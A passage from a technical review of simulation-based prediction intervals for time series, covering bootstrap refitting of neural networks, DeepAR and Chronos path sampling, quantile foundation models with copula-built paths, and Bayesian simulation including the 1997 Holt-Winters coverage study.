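| 10 | 200 | 84.8% (3.95) | 86.6% (4.35) | 1.02 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 500, shorter training | 96.1% (4.63) | 95.5% (4.65) | 1.40 | 1.36 |

The fifth column gives the variance implied by the plain interval's width if the residuals are normal. Comparing it with the variance of the forecast errors, in the last column, explains most of the coverage figures. With one lag, the two variances are close and the plain interval does well. With ten lags and 200 observations, the forecast errors have a variance of 1.81, but the interval's width implies only 1.02. If the errors are normal, these two variances imply 86% coverage, close to the 84.8% that Wu found.

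The networks learned remarkably little from the longer models. The sine term has a variance of about 0.5 and the shocks have a variance of 1, so always forecasting 0 would give a mean squared error of about 1.5. The ten-lag network did worse than that with 200 observations, and the five-lag network only matched it with 500. Always forecasting 0 and resampling the past values of the series would give intervals about 4.8 wide with close to 95% coverage.

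The last row is not comparable with the others. To save computing time, Wu trained these networks for 50 passes through the data instead of 100, in batches of 50 observations instead of 10, and halved the number of refits to 500. Each network trained on 500 observations therefore received 500 weight adjustments instead of 5,000, fewer than the 2,000 that the networks with 200 observations received. The shorter training may well have improved the coverage, since a network that stops early has less opportunity to fit noise. The residual variance and the squared forecast error nearly agree in this row, so the plain interval has about the right width and refitting adds nothing.

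This matters for Wu's comparison with a kernel smoother, an older method that forecasts with a weighted average of the values that followed similar stretches of the past. Wu highlights the ten-lag model with 500 observations, where refitted intervals covered 95.5% of outcomes with the deep network and 89.8% with the smoother. The network's advantage there may come largely from the shorter training. With 200 observations and the usual training, the network's refitted intervals covered only 86.6% of outcomes, though this was still well above the smoother's 63.9%.

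The smoother overfitted most severely with 50 observations and ten lags. Its plain intervals had an average width of 0.08 and covered 2.1% of outcomes. No two stretches of ten values were much alike, so the smoother apparently gave nearly all the weight to the closest one. When it fitted the past, the closest stretch to each observation was that observation's own, so the residuals almost vanished. Its forecasts in effect repeated some unrelated past value. The difference between two unrelated values has a variance of 2 × 1.5 = 3, which matches the smoother's mean squared error of 3.00. Refitting raised its coverage to 15.0%.

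### What refitting cannot repair

Refitting increased the coverage of the ten-lag network with 200 observations from 84.8% to 86.6%. The wider interval allows for a variance of about 1.23, so refitting accounted for roughly a quarter of the missing 0.8 of variance. It should have accounted for all of it, since it is meant to measure estimation error.

The likely reason is bias. The artificial histories are generated with the fitted network in place of the true function. Suppose a network has learned nothing about the sine and always forecasts 0. Its forecasts miss the entire sine term, which has a variance of 0.5. But the histories it generates contain no sine term, so the refitted networks have a much easier task and make smaller errors.

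If that were the only problem, the interval would be wide enough, because the missed sine term would go into the residuals and raise their variance to 1.5. But with 200 observations, the network also fitted noise, which brought the residual variance back down to about 1.0 and made the forecasts worse. Refitting can detect the error from fitting noise, because the refitted networks fit noise too, but not the pattern that the original network failed to learn.

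Earlier papers discuss this difficulty. *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models* points out that the bootstrap cannot exactly capture the bias of an estimator that doesn't assume a particular form. For kernel smoothers, *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* corrects for bias, which it treats as necessary for the interval to capture estimation error several steps ahead. Its algorithm generates the artificial histories with one degree of smoothing and re-estimates the model with another. Wu's procedure for networks has no bias correction. It trains every network with the same design and settings, and assumes that the errors will then behave alike.

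Cross-validation errors would help more at the first step. For the ten-lag network with 200 observations, their variance should be close to the actual forecast error variance of 1.81, which would bring one-step coverage to about 95%. Ten-fold cross-validation needs only ten extra training runs, compared with a thousand for refitting. At long horizons, however, the intervals would be at least 10% too wide, because each simulated step would add a shock with a variance of 1.81, while the series itself has a variance of only 1.5. If cross-validation errors are larger than the variation in the series, a forecaster should probably choose a simpler model instead of a wider interval.

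The wrong choice of model can also make the artificial histories unreliable. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (2025) shows this for series of counts, such as the number of accidents per week. Its intervals are for the predicted probability of a future value, not the value itself, but the bootstrap works in a similar way. Coverage was systematically too low when the forecaster used the wrong count model both to predict and to generate the histories. When the histories came from a method that assumed no particular model, coverage approached 95% as the series grew, even though the forecaster still predicted with the wrong model. Refitting a network on histories generated by the same network corresponds to the first, less reliable design.

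### Seven long yearly series

Wu's test on real data uses M4, a forecasting competition with 100,000 series. Only seven of its yearly series have between 300 and 350 observations, enough for long tests with moving windows. Wu converted each series to yearly changes and forecast one to five years ahead. Averaged over the five horizons and the seven series, the deep networks' coverage was:

| Lags | Window of 50: plain | Window of 50: refitted | Window of 100: plain | Window of 100: refitted |
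|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 86.2% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 80.3% | 51.0% | 62.4% |

With ten lags and a window of 100, refitting raises coverage by 11 points, its largest gain in the table, but more than a third of the outcomes still fall outside the 95% intervals. Using one lag instead of ten raises coverage by 38 points without refitting. The one-lag intervals without refitting are also narrower on average than the refitted ten-lag intervals, at 211 units compared with 239. This average is only a rough guide to width because the series with the largest values have the most weight in it.

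Coverage gets worse with more data, which is odd. The yearly changes in a growing series tend to get larger over time, so a longer window contains more of the small early changes and may understate the current uncertainty. That might explain the 1.5-point drop with one lag, but the 25-point drop with ten lags is more likely due to overfitting. If Wu kept the training settings from the simulations, the networks had twice as many weight updates with a window of 100 as with a window of 50. Under the theory, the network should also be larger when there are more observations.

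The results for ten lags and a window of 100 also vary widely between series, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the plain intervals and 15 for the refitted ones. The seven series are enough to show that these intervals can fail badly, but too few to establish a typical figure.

Wu concludes that the refitted deep network is the best choice because forecasters don't know the right number of lags, and the network's coverage depends less on that number than the kernel smoother's does. The smoother is indeed more sensitive to the number of lags. With ten lags and a window of 100, its refitted intervals covered only 38.9%. With one lag, however, it covered slightly more than the network, at 90.3% against 89.1%. Forecasters can also use cross-validation to compare one lag with ten before any simulation starts. Wu skipped this step to focus on the intervals, and leaves a practical rule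 for choosing the lags to further work.

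## DeepAR and Chronos: networks that draw paths from a learned distribution

The networks in the previous section output one number, so every simulated shock came from the same pool of residuals, in both calm and turbulent periods. A network can instead output a distribution for the next value. The program draws a value from that distribution, feeds it back to the network as if it were an observation, and repeats this up to horizon h. The quantiles of many such paths still give the interval, but the simulation doesn't need residuals.

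DeepAR (2017) and Chronos (2024), both from Amazon, draw future paths from a learned distribution. Most of the newer models that have replaced them predict the quantiles for every horizon directly, without drawing paths.

### DeepAR: one network for 500,000 products

In *DeepAR*, Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) use a single network to forecast weekly sales of more than 500,000 Amazon products. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a list of numbers, its state, from one week to the next. Each week it computes a new state from the latest sales figure, the old state, and inputs such as the time of year and the product category. It then uses the new state to compute the parameters of a distribution for the next sales figure.

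For sales counts, this is a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and shape α, whose variance is μ + αμ². If the network outputs μ = 2 and α = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2 and the chance of selling nothing is 25%. In a busy season with μ = 20 and the same α, the standard deviation would be 14.8. If the program draws a 3 in the week with μ = 2, the network uses it to update its state and might output μ = 2.3 for the following week.

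Training adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of the observed sales. All products share the same weights, so the network can forecast a new product from the early sales of similar ones. The network computes its forecasts from 200 sampled paths.

Training was difficult because sales volumes varied widely between products. Salinas and colleagues divided each series by roughly its average, and trained more often on products with high sales. On a sample of 39,700 products, DeepAR's quantile forecasts had an average loss 23% below that of the strongest earlier method. A network with the same kind of distribution but without these two adjustments did 17% worse than the earlier method.

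### Chronos: values as tokens

Chronos borrows its design from language models, which predict the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, turned numbers into such a vocabulary as follows:

1. Divide the series by the average absolute value of its history.
2. Split the range from −15 to 15 into 4,094 equal bins, and replace each scaled value with the number of its bin. These bin numbers are the tokens.
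3. Train a standard language model to predict a probability for every possible next token.
4. To forecast, draw a token from these probabilities, add it to the sequence, and repeat.
5. Convert the tokens back to bin centres and undo the scaling.

For a series that averages 200, neighbouring bins are about 1.5 units apart and simulated values must stay between −3,000 and 3,000. These limits are usually harmless, but a series that moves between 9,990 and 10,010 has bins 73 units apart, so nearly all of its variation is lost. A strong trend can also carry a series out of the range.

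The bins let the distribution take any shape. If a shop is either closed or busy, the model can put high probability on zero and on 200, with almost none in between. The model has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins represent similar values, because the training loss penalises a prediction one bin away from the truth as much as one a thousand bins away.

Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on about 890,000 real series, mixtures of these series, and artificial series. It could then forecast new series without further fitting. On 27 datasets it had not seen, it did about as well as the best networks trained separately on each dataset.

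"Chronos: Learning the Language of Time Series" estimated the model's quantiles from only 20 paths, which makes intervals too narrow. With the usual interpolation between sorted values, an 80% interval from N paths covers on average 0.8 × (N − 1)/(N + 1) of future values, even if the model is perfect. This is 72% for 20 paths and 79.97% for 5,000.

### Compared with resampled residuals

A learned distribution can widen and narrow with the state of the series. In the Amazon data, DeepAR's uncertainty increased in the last quarter, when sales are harder to predict, and decreased soon afterwards. The earlier state space method assumed that uncertainty would grow linearly with the horizon. A residual bootstrap with additive shocks would give December and February the same spread. It could also add a shock of −8 to a forecast of two sales and simulate sales of −6, which is impossible under the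 negative binomial distribution.

Chronos can also draw shocks larger than any in the history of the series being forecast, because its training data includes other series with large shocks. How accurately it reproduces the frequency of such shocks depends on how similar those series are to the one being forecast.

Overfitting makes the spread that DeepAR learns too small, just as it makes residuals too small. In a bootstrap, the forecaster can correct this by drawing from cross-validation errors instead of residuals, without changing the network. DeepAR's spread depends on the network's weights, so correcting it requires retraining the network or adjusting the forecasts afterwards.

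As with the lynx network, the intervals omit the uncertainty in the weights, but they can include the uncertainty about the individual series. The plug-in interval for a short AR(1) series was too narrow because it treated the estimated coefficient as exact. A network trained on thousands of short autoregressions with different coefficients isn't given the coefficients. It learns how widely the next value varies after similar histories, and that spread includes the uncertainty about the coefficient. This works only if the training series resemble the new one.

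### Errors that build up along a path

During training, the network always receives the real previous values, but when it forecasts, it receives values it has drawn itself. This would make no difference if every one-step distribution were exactly right, because drawing from them in sequence would then give the correct distribution of whole paths. With an imperfect network, the errors can accumulate. If each step in the forecast of a growing series builds on the previous value and adds an error of 1%, the path is 15% too high after 14 steps and 89% too high after 64. A drawn value can also take the network into a region where it had little training data and where its next distribution may be badly wrong.

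Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments. They also tried mixing simulated values into the training data, which slowed training without making the forecasts noticeably more accurate.

Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, found that step-by-step sampling can make forecasts worse. They tested three pretrained models that output quantiles for many horizons at once: TimesFM from Google, TiRex, and Chronos-Bolt, the successor to Chronos. For each model, they compared step-by-step sampling with paths built from a single set of quantile forecasts, using a method described below. On the daily series of the M4 competition, the single-pass paths scored better at the longer horizons of the two-week forecast. On one series with a nearly linear trend, some step-by-step paths suddenly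 began to grow exponentially.

The test may exaggerate the problem. These models were trained and intended to predict many steps at once, but the test sampled them one step at a time. They also output no quantiles below 10% or above 90%, so a fifth of the draws at every step came from extrapolated tails, and those draws were then used as input for later steps. A model trained to give a full distribution one step ahead might accumulate less error.

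The difference in speed is clearer. Drawing 1,000 paths of 24 steps one step at a time takes 24,000 evaluations of the network, although a computer can run many of them in parallel. In the experiment by Baron and colleagues, building the paths from a single pass through the network was 3.7 times as fast as drawing them step by step for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM.

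### Quantiles for every horizon at once

A network learns to predict a quantile directly by minimising the quantile loss. For quantile level q, the loss is the distance between the observation and the forecast, multiplied by q if the observation is above the forecast and by 1 − q if it is below. If the forecast of the 90% quantile is 100, an observation of 110 gives a loss of 9 and an observation of 90 gives a loss of 1. The expected loss is smallest at the true quantile. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by 2/α, so its expected value is also smallest when the ends are the true quantiles.

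The network learns the quantiles for ten steps ahead from real outcomes ten steps ahead, so an error at the first step does not feed into the tenth. The quantiles also have no sampling error from a limited number of paths.

Amazon moved to this approach with Chronos-Bolt in late 2024. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model of the same name that predicts 21 quantiles per step, from 1% to 99%, and also accepts related series and outside inputs. An extended paper with the same title (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of 1,024 steps in one pass and a speed of 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics processor.

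Google's TimesFM switched later. Its earlier versions forecast one block of values at a time, which Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, say caused delays and compounding errors. TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, predicts nine quantiles for the whole horizon in a single pass.

The standard test for these models is fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks. A model's skill score is the average percentage by which its quantile loss is lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from one season earlier. The scores below come from Ansari and colleagues (2025), except those for the two TimesFM models, which come from *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both teams are mainly from Amazon.

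| Model | Source of the quantiles | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | network, all steps at once | 49.0 |
| Chronos-2 | network, all steps at once | 47.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | network, block by block | 42.2 |
| Chronos-Bolt | network, all steps at once | 38.9 |
| Automatic ARIMA | fitted to each series | 20.6 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | fitted to each series | −26.8 |

The top two models get part of their lead from related series and outside inputs, which are available in 68 of the tasks. TimesFM-2.5 uses neither, and its score is still twice that of ARIMA. DeepAR is no longer competitive. In the 2026 paper, Chronos-2 scored 15.1 points more than a network called TFT, the best model trained separately for each task, so DeepAR was at least that far behind Chronos-2.

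We can't tell from these scores how much of the progress comes from predicting quantiles directly, because the newer models also differ in design and training data. Unlike Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.5 works block by block, and it scores better.

The scores also don't test 95% intervals, because fev-bench uses only the quantiles from 10% to 90%. TimesFM-3 outputs only these quantiles, so the widest interval it gives directly is 80%. With Chronos-2, a 95% interval requires interpolating between the 1% and 5% quantiles at one end and the 95% and 99% quantiles at the other. For a normal distribution, linear interpolation makes the interval about 6% too wide. The quantiles can also come out in the wrong order, for example with the 80% quantile below the 70% quantile. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) mentions this problem for Chronos-Bolt. Sorting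 the quantiles corrects the order.

### Twelve good intervals and no total

Like the separate intervals in the electricity section, separate quantiles do not determine how the steps move together. Nixtla, in its documentation for the forecasting library NeuralForecast, gives the example of an airline with capacity for 5,800 passengers over the next twelve months. Suppose that the forecast for each month is normal with a mean of 470 and a standard deviation of 20. The probability that the total exceeds capacity could be almost anything up to 25%:

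| Dependence between months | Standard deviation of the total | Probability of exceeding 5,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 69 | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months, fading with distance | 168 | 17% |
| All months high or low together | 240 | 25% |

According to *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025), crossing times and other questions about the whole path also require adding a model of dependence if the forecaster has only quantiles.

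Salinas and colleagues measured the effect in 2017 by shuffling the values at each step among DeepAR's sampled paths, which leaves every single-week interval unchanged. For nine-week totals, the shuffled forecasts were less well calibrated, and their loss at the 90% quantile was 10% higher.

### Rebuilding paths from quantiles

The method that Baron and colleagues used adds the dependence afterwards. It relies on a copula, which is a joint distribution for the ranks of several variables, separate from the distribution of each variable:

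1. Run the model once to get the quantiles for every step.
2. Compute ρ, the correlation between neighbouring values in the history of the series.
3. Simulate a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, scaled so that every value is standard normal.
4. Convert each value to a probability with the normal distribution function.
5. At each step, read off the forecast quantile for that probability, interpolating between the quantiles that the model provides.

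Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the first two simulated values are 1.0 and 0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 84% and 69%. If the model's 80% and 90% quantiles for the first step are 108 and 113, the path starts at about 110. If its 60% and 70% quantiles for the second step are 103 and 106, the path continues at about 105.7. Further paths can be drawn using only new random numbers, without rerunning the model.

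For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8 from the earlier sections, joining the correct forecast distributions with this recipe gives a 95% half-width of 25.4 for the sum of the next twelve values, close to the exact 24.6. The recipe slightly overstates the dependence at the start, using a correlation of 0.8 between the first two forecast errors when the true value is 0.62.

It should do much worse on a series with a steady trend and independent noise. The trend pushes ρ close to 1 even though the forecast errors are independent, so the interval for a twelve-step total would be up to 3.5 times too wide. Estimating ρ from residuals might fix this, but it gave slightly worse paths on average in the tests by Yao and colleagues described below.

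NeuralForecast's simulate function offers the same type of copula, a Gaussian one, and an alternative called the Schaake shuffle. The shuffle takes past stretches of the series as templates, one for each path, and ranks the simulated values at each step in the same order as the templates' values. If the third template has the highest value of all the templates at step 1 and the lowest at step 2, the third path gets the highest simulated value at step 1 and the lowest at step 2. This can reproduce patterns that a single correlation misses. A strong upward trend is a problem here too, because the latest template would rank highest at every step unless the program removes the trend first.

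Paths from the two methods look nearly the same when plotted, so Nixtla recommends comparing their step-to-step rank correlation and the length of their runs above the median with the same measures in the history. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes estimating such dependence between steps from limited data as a key difficulty.

### Paths and quantiles compared on the same model

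PathFM, a model by Yao and colleagues, avoids both slow sampling and separate quantiles. It starts with random noise for every future step and transforms all of it at once into a complete path. It produces 32 paths in 52 milliseconds, about a third of the time TimesFM-3 takes to produce its quantiles.

They also built a benchmark for paths from 94 of the fev-bench tasks. It combines six scores, including scores for the total, the maximum and the time at which the series first crosses a threshold. As on fev-bench, 0 corresponds to the seasonal naive forecast. Quantile models can take part once something joins their quantiles into paths:

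| Dependence between steps | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Same rank at every step | 46.0 | 47.4 |
| Autoregressive ranks, ρ from the history | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Autoregressive ranks, ρ from residuals | 51.6 | 53.0 |

The larger PathFM scored 54.6, which is not significantly better than TimesFM-3 with the simple recipe. More elaborate copulas did not beat the recipe either.

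Comparing different models mixes the quality of their intervals with that of the dependence between steps. To separate the two, Yao and colleagues kept all 128 values that PathFM had drawn at each step and changed only how they were linked into paths. PathFM's own links scored 55.2, autoregressive ranks 53.2 and independent ranks 46.7. The learned links are better than autoregressive ranks by a margin well outside the sampling error, but autoregressive ranks achieve about three-quarters of the gain over independence.

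PathFM had its largest lead over TimesFM-3, 3.2 points, when both models saw only the last 64 observations. Yao and colleagues say this is because ρ is hard to estimate from a short history. That is plausible, but the quantiles of TimesFM-3 may also lose more accuracy when the history is short, and this comparison does not separate the two effects.

A model that draws paths can still forecast poorly. Toto-1.0, an older model that samples its forecasts block by block, scored only 24.6 and did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on changes from one step to the next. PathFM's intervals are not fully calibrated, since its 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes with 512 paths. Increasing the number of paths from 32 to 1,024 raised the coverage of its 80% intervals by 4 percentage points. The formula given above for Chronos predicts a rise of 4.7 points for paths drawn from the true distribution,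 so most of the improvement probably came from reducing the error caused by using few paths.

*When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) tests the problem from the electricity section, where one uncertain forecast is an input to another. Using five models on three datasets, it compares forecasting both series together with forecasting the input first and passing on either its median or a set of sampled paths. Passing on the median gave lower coverage than the joint forecast in all 15 cases. Sampled paths always did better than the median, recovering a median of 77% of the lost coverage across the cases, but their coverage was still generally below both the joint forecast's and the nominal 80%.

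The difference between feeding back a median and feeding back a draw becomes very large over very long horizons. Yao and colleagues retrained the original Chronos and Chronos-2 on chaotic systems, whose paths never settle down, and used each model to continue those paths for 4,096 steps. Chronos fed back random draws, while Chronos-2 fed back its own point forecasts. Chronos-2 was more accurate over the first 64 steps, with an average percentage error of 21%, compared with 25% for Chronos. But the values its paths visited were much further from those the real systems visit, at a distance of 9.7 compared with 0.4 for Chronos.

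## Seasonal forecasts with Bayesian simulation: the 1997 Holt-Winters study

Refitting a model to artificial histories is one way to vary its parameters from path to path. Bayesian forecasters instead start with a probability distribution for the parameters, update it with the observed series, and draw new parameter values from the updated distribution for each path.

### From prior to forecast distribution

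The prior distribution describes how plausible the forecaster considers each parameter value before looking at the series. The likelihood is the probability of the observed series given each parameter value. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

Suppose the smoothing parameter α of a simple smoothing model can only be 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability. If the observed series is three times as probable under 0.2, the posterior probabilities are 75% and 25%. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 10, the forecast error variance four steps ahead is 112 for α = 0.2 and 292 for α = 0.8. If both values give the same current level, averaging over them gives a variance of 0.75 × 112 + 0.25 × 292 = 157.

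The averaged forecast distribution is the posterior predictive distribution. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, write it for one step ahead as

p(y(T+1) | data) = ∫ p(y(T+1) | θ, data) · p(θ | data) dθ

where θ stands for all the parameters. The integral rarely has an exact solution, so forecasters simulate it:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
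2. Run the real series through the model with these values to find the current level, trend and seasonal pattern. An autoregression needs only its last p values.
3. Draw shocks from the model's shock distribution, using the drawn variance, and simulate a path as in the bootstrap.
4. Repeat, and take quantiles at each horizon.

Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, credit Thompson and Miller's "Sampling the Future" (1986) with this approach for autoregressions. Liu explains that Thompson and Miller needed simulation because, with normal shocks and a convenient prior, the joint distribution of the next h values is a product of h Student's t-distributions, but the distribution of the last value alone requires a multiple integral.

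Each path has to keep the same parameters from start to finish. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, 25 observations and a last value of 3, uncertainty about the coefficient adds 0.33 to the two-step variance. Drawing a new coefficient at each step would add only 0.17, because the errors would partly cancel.

### Agreement in a simple autoregression

If the shock variance σ² is known and the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value of the coefficient, the posterior for the coefficient is normal. Its mean is the least squares estimate, and its variance is σ² divided by the sum of the squared lagged values. One step ahead,

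predictive variance = σ² + y(T)² × (posterior variance of the coefficient)

In the example this is 1 + 9 × 0.0144 = 1.13, and refitting gives the same value to first order. In the bootstrap, 0.0144 measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, but in the Bayesian calculation it measures how uncertain the true coefficient is, given this sample.

The intervals have the same width but may have different centres. In the earlier example of a biased estimate, the bootstrap of Pascual and colleagues included the bias twice, and the predictive roots corrected it. A flat prior leaves the interval centred on the original forecast, so the bias is neither doubled nor corrected.

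When σ is also unknown, Helske and Nyblom use flat priors for the coefficients and for log σ. The one-step interval is then exactly the one from ordinary regression:

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, X contains a constant and the past lagged values, x contains the latest ones, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 observations and one lag, a 90% interval is about 7% wider than the plug-in interval. Helske and Nyblom tested this method on 50,000 simulated series for each of several coefficients. Coverage was close to 90% for every coefficient, including 89.4% at 0.9, while coverage of the plug-in intervals stayed below 88%.

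For longer horizons, they draw only the parameters, not the shocks. Given the parameters, the future value is normally distributed, so they average the normal probabilities over the draws and solve for the two interval limits. This is faster and more precise than taking quantiles of simulated values, but it produces no paths, so a forecaster who needs the annual peak still has to draw shocks.

### Where the two methods part

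Near a unit root, the least squares estimate is usually too low, and a flat prior leaves the posterior centred on that estimate. Helske and Nyblom got the best coverage there with Berger and Yang's prior, which puts half its probability on coefficients outside the range from −1 to 1. Jeffreys's prior, a standard choice derived from how much information the data provide about each value, covers only that range but puts more weight near the ends. It puts 29% of its probability beyond ±0.9, compared with 10% for a uniform prior on the same range.

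In a short series, a choice of this kind can show in the forecast. Helske and Nyblom fitted an AR(1) to Spain's annual economic growth from 1962 to 2001 and forecast the next ten years. Their 90% intervals for 2011 were:

| Method | Interval for growth in 2011 | Coverage in simulations from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −0.4% to 7.5% | 85.0% |
| Flat prior | −1.1% to 8.0% | 89.2% |
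| Jeffreys's prior | −1.1% to 9.8% | 89.5% |

The two Bayesian intervals have nearly the same average coverage, but for this series one is 20% wider than the other. The calculation with Jeffreys's prior also used the probability of the first observation. That observation was far from the mean, which made a high coefficient look more plausible. Helske and Nyblom preferred the flat prior here, although Jeffreys's prior had done slightly better in some of their simulations. None of the intervals included the slump of 2009, since a posterior based on data from 1962 to 2001 contains no information about a later banking crisis.

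A more informative prior can substantially reduce the interval's coverage if it is wrong. Suppose the AR(1) coefficient is 0.8 and the estimate is exactly right, but the forecaster's prior is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean is then 0.62. Starting from a last value of 3, the 95% interval covers 92.5% of outcomes one step ahead and about 86% five steps ahead. The forecaster would have no warning, because the posterior is narrower than it would be with a flat prior.

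Helske, in *Prediction and interpolation of time series by state space models*, cites a proof by Andrews (2000) that the bootstrap can fail when a parameter lies at the edge of its permitted range, however long the series is. Suppose a smoothing parameter is truly 0 and cannot be negative. About half of all samples then give an estimate of exactly 0. But if the forecaster's sample gives an estimate one standard error above 0, only 16% of the artificial histories will give 0. A longer series shrinks the standard error but does not make such estimates less common. In a Bayesian analysis, the prior rules out negative values.

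A Bayesian interval based on a normal likelihood has the same fault as the formula when the shocks are not normal. In Helske and Nyblom's study, Student's t and Laplace shocks usually reduced coverage by a percentage point or less, but both distributions are symmetric, unlike the exponential shocks in the earlier AR(1) example. A Bayesian forecaster can use a different distribution in the likelihood but must choose its form, whereas a residual bootstrap takes the shape from the data.

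### Four intervals for Holt-Winters

The additive Holt-Winters method extends Holt's linear trend with a seasonal pattern. With m seasons in a year, its model is

y(t) = ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1) + c(t−m) + ε(t)

where c is the seasonal effect. After each observation, the level, slope and seasonal effect change by α, β and γ times the shock. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, chose it because businesses used it widely but relied on rules of thumb for the intervals. The title fits because the model is equivalent to a seasonal ARIMA model. They compared four methods:

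- The heuristic method is a rule from a forecasting textbook by Bowerman and O'Connell.
- The plug-in method uses maximum likelihood estimates and normal quantiles.
- The linear approximation adds a variance for error in the smoothing parameters. It works out how much each forecast would change if a parameter changed slightly, as in the AR(1) calculation with 3hφʰ⁻¹, and again uses normal quantiles.
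- Bayesian simulation also allows for error in σ, and draws paths.

For the fourth method, Snyder and colleagues sampled from an approximation to the posterior. They drew σ² from an inverted gamma distribution, a common posterior for a variance, and then drew the three smoothing parameters from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, setting any negative draw to zero. They then simulated future values with normal shocks. To set the limits, they discarded the simulated values farthest from the point forecast and used the smallest and largest of the rest, rather than taking quantiles.

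Setting negative draws to zero is a rough way to impose the constraint. If the estimate is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, it puts 16% of the probability on exactly zero and gives an average draw of 0.108. Discarding the negative draws would give 0.129. Helske describes a more accurate method, importance sampling, which draws from a similar normal approximation but weights each draw by

prior × likelihood ÷ density of the approximation

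Negative draws get a weight of zero, and the other weights correct for the posterior not being quite normal.

A bigger omission is the uncertainty in the starting values. Snyder and colleagues computed the initial level, slope and seasonal pattern from the first three years of data and then treated them as exact. They report that these values had little effect once the smoothing parameters were above zero, and that varying them caused numerical problems. The first claim is easier to accept for the level than for the seasonal pattern. With γ = 0.1, each year removes only about a tenth of the error in a starting seasonal value, so about 73% of it remains after three years, the full length of their shortest monthly series.

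### Coverage in the 1997 simulations

The quarterly series had 16, 36 or 72 observations and the monthly series had 36 or 72. All began at a level of 100 with a slope of 2. Snyder and colleagues varied the seasonal swing (0 or 30), the standard deviation of the shocks (5 or 20) and the smoothing parameters. They set α to 0, 0.2 or 0.8, and the other two parameters to 0 when α was 0 and to 0.1 otherwise. For each combination, they generated ten series and computed 90%, 95% and 99% forecast intervals for up to eight quarters or 24 months ahead.

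The table shows average coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, as in the results of Snyder and Grose.

| Setting, normal shocks | Heuristic | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quarterly** | | | | |
| 16 observations | 65 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| 36 observations | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| 72 observations | 90 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| One quarter ahead | 89 | 88 | 95 | 97 |
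| Eight quarters ahead | 69 | 78 | 86 | 88 |
| α = 0 | 85 | 86 | 95 | 97 |
| α = 0.8 | 74 | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| **Monthly** | | | | |
| 36 observations | 41 | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| 72 observations | 76 | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| One month ahead | 83 | 82 | 91 | 97 |
| 24 months ahead | 45 | 88 | 91 | 95 |

For 95% intervals, average coverage in the quarterly series is about 76% with the plug-in method, 85% with the linear approximation and 86% with Bayesian simulation. The monthly figures are 78%, 83% and 90%. Most of the quarterly improvement therefore comes from allowing for error in the smoothing parameters, which the linear approximation does almost as well as simulation. In the short monthly series, simulation does much better than the linear approximation.

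Coverage was highest for every method when the true smoothing parameters were zero. A likely reason is that any error in the estimates must then make them too high. Estimates that are too high make the interval widen too quickly, which offsets some of the other errors.

Snyder and colleagues concluded that Bayesian simulation was the best of the four methods unless the sample was large. They considered the median score a better guide than the mean. For the monthly series, Bayesian simulation had a median score of 101 but a mean of 95, because its intervals varied so much in quality. According to the tables, 36% of the monthly Bayesian intervals had 100% coverage, compared with 10% of the plug-in intervals. Even at the 90% level, a fifth of the Bayesian intervals did. A 90% interval that contains practically every possible outcome is probably about twice as wide as it should be.

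The trend parameter may be responsible. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a shock changes the forecast 23 months later by 2.5 times the shock's size. If the simulation draws a β of 0.3, the multiple rises to 7.1, and 36 months of data are too few to rule out such values. Snyder and colleagues don't report widths or an interval score, so we can't tell whether the additional coverage was worth any added width.

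The study is also smaller than it looks, because the 8,640 quarterly intervals with normal shocks come from only 360 series, with 24 intervals each. A second run with outliers gave almost the same coverage, but it was an easy test because four-fifths of the shocks were standard normal and the rest had four times the variance. A normal 95% interval with the correct overall variance would still have had 94.6% coverage.

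### A full posterior on 3,003 series

Bermúdez, Segura and Vercher returned to the same model in *Bayesian forecasting with the Holt–Winters model* (2010), where they restricted the smoothing parameters to values between 0 and 1. In *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023), Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues describe the resulting intervals as accurate.

Smyl and colleagues went further and changed the model as well. Their R package, Rlgt, fits this version to series without seasons:

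forecast = ℓ + γ·ℓ^ρ + λ·b

scale of the shocks = σ·forecast^τ + ξ

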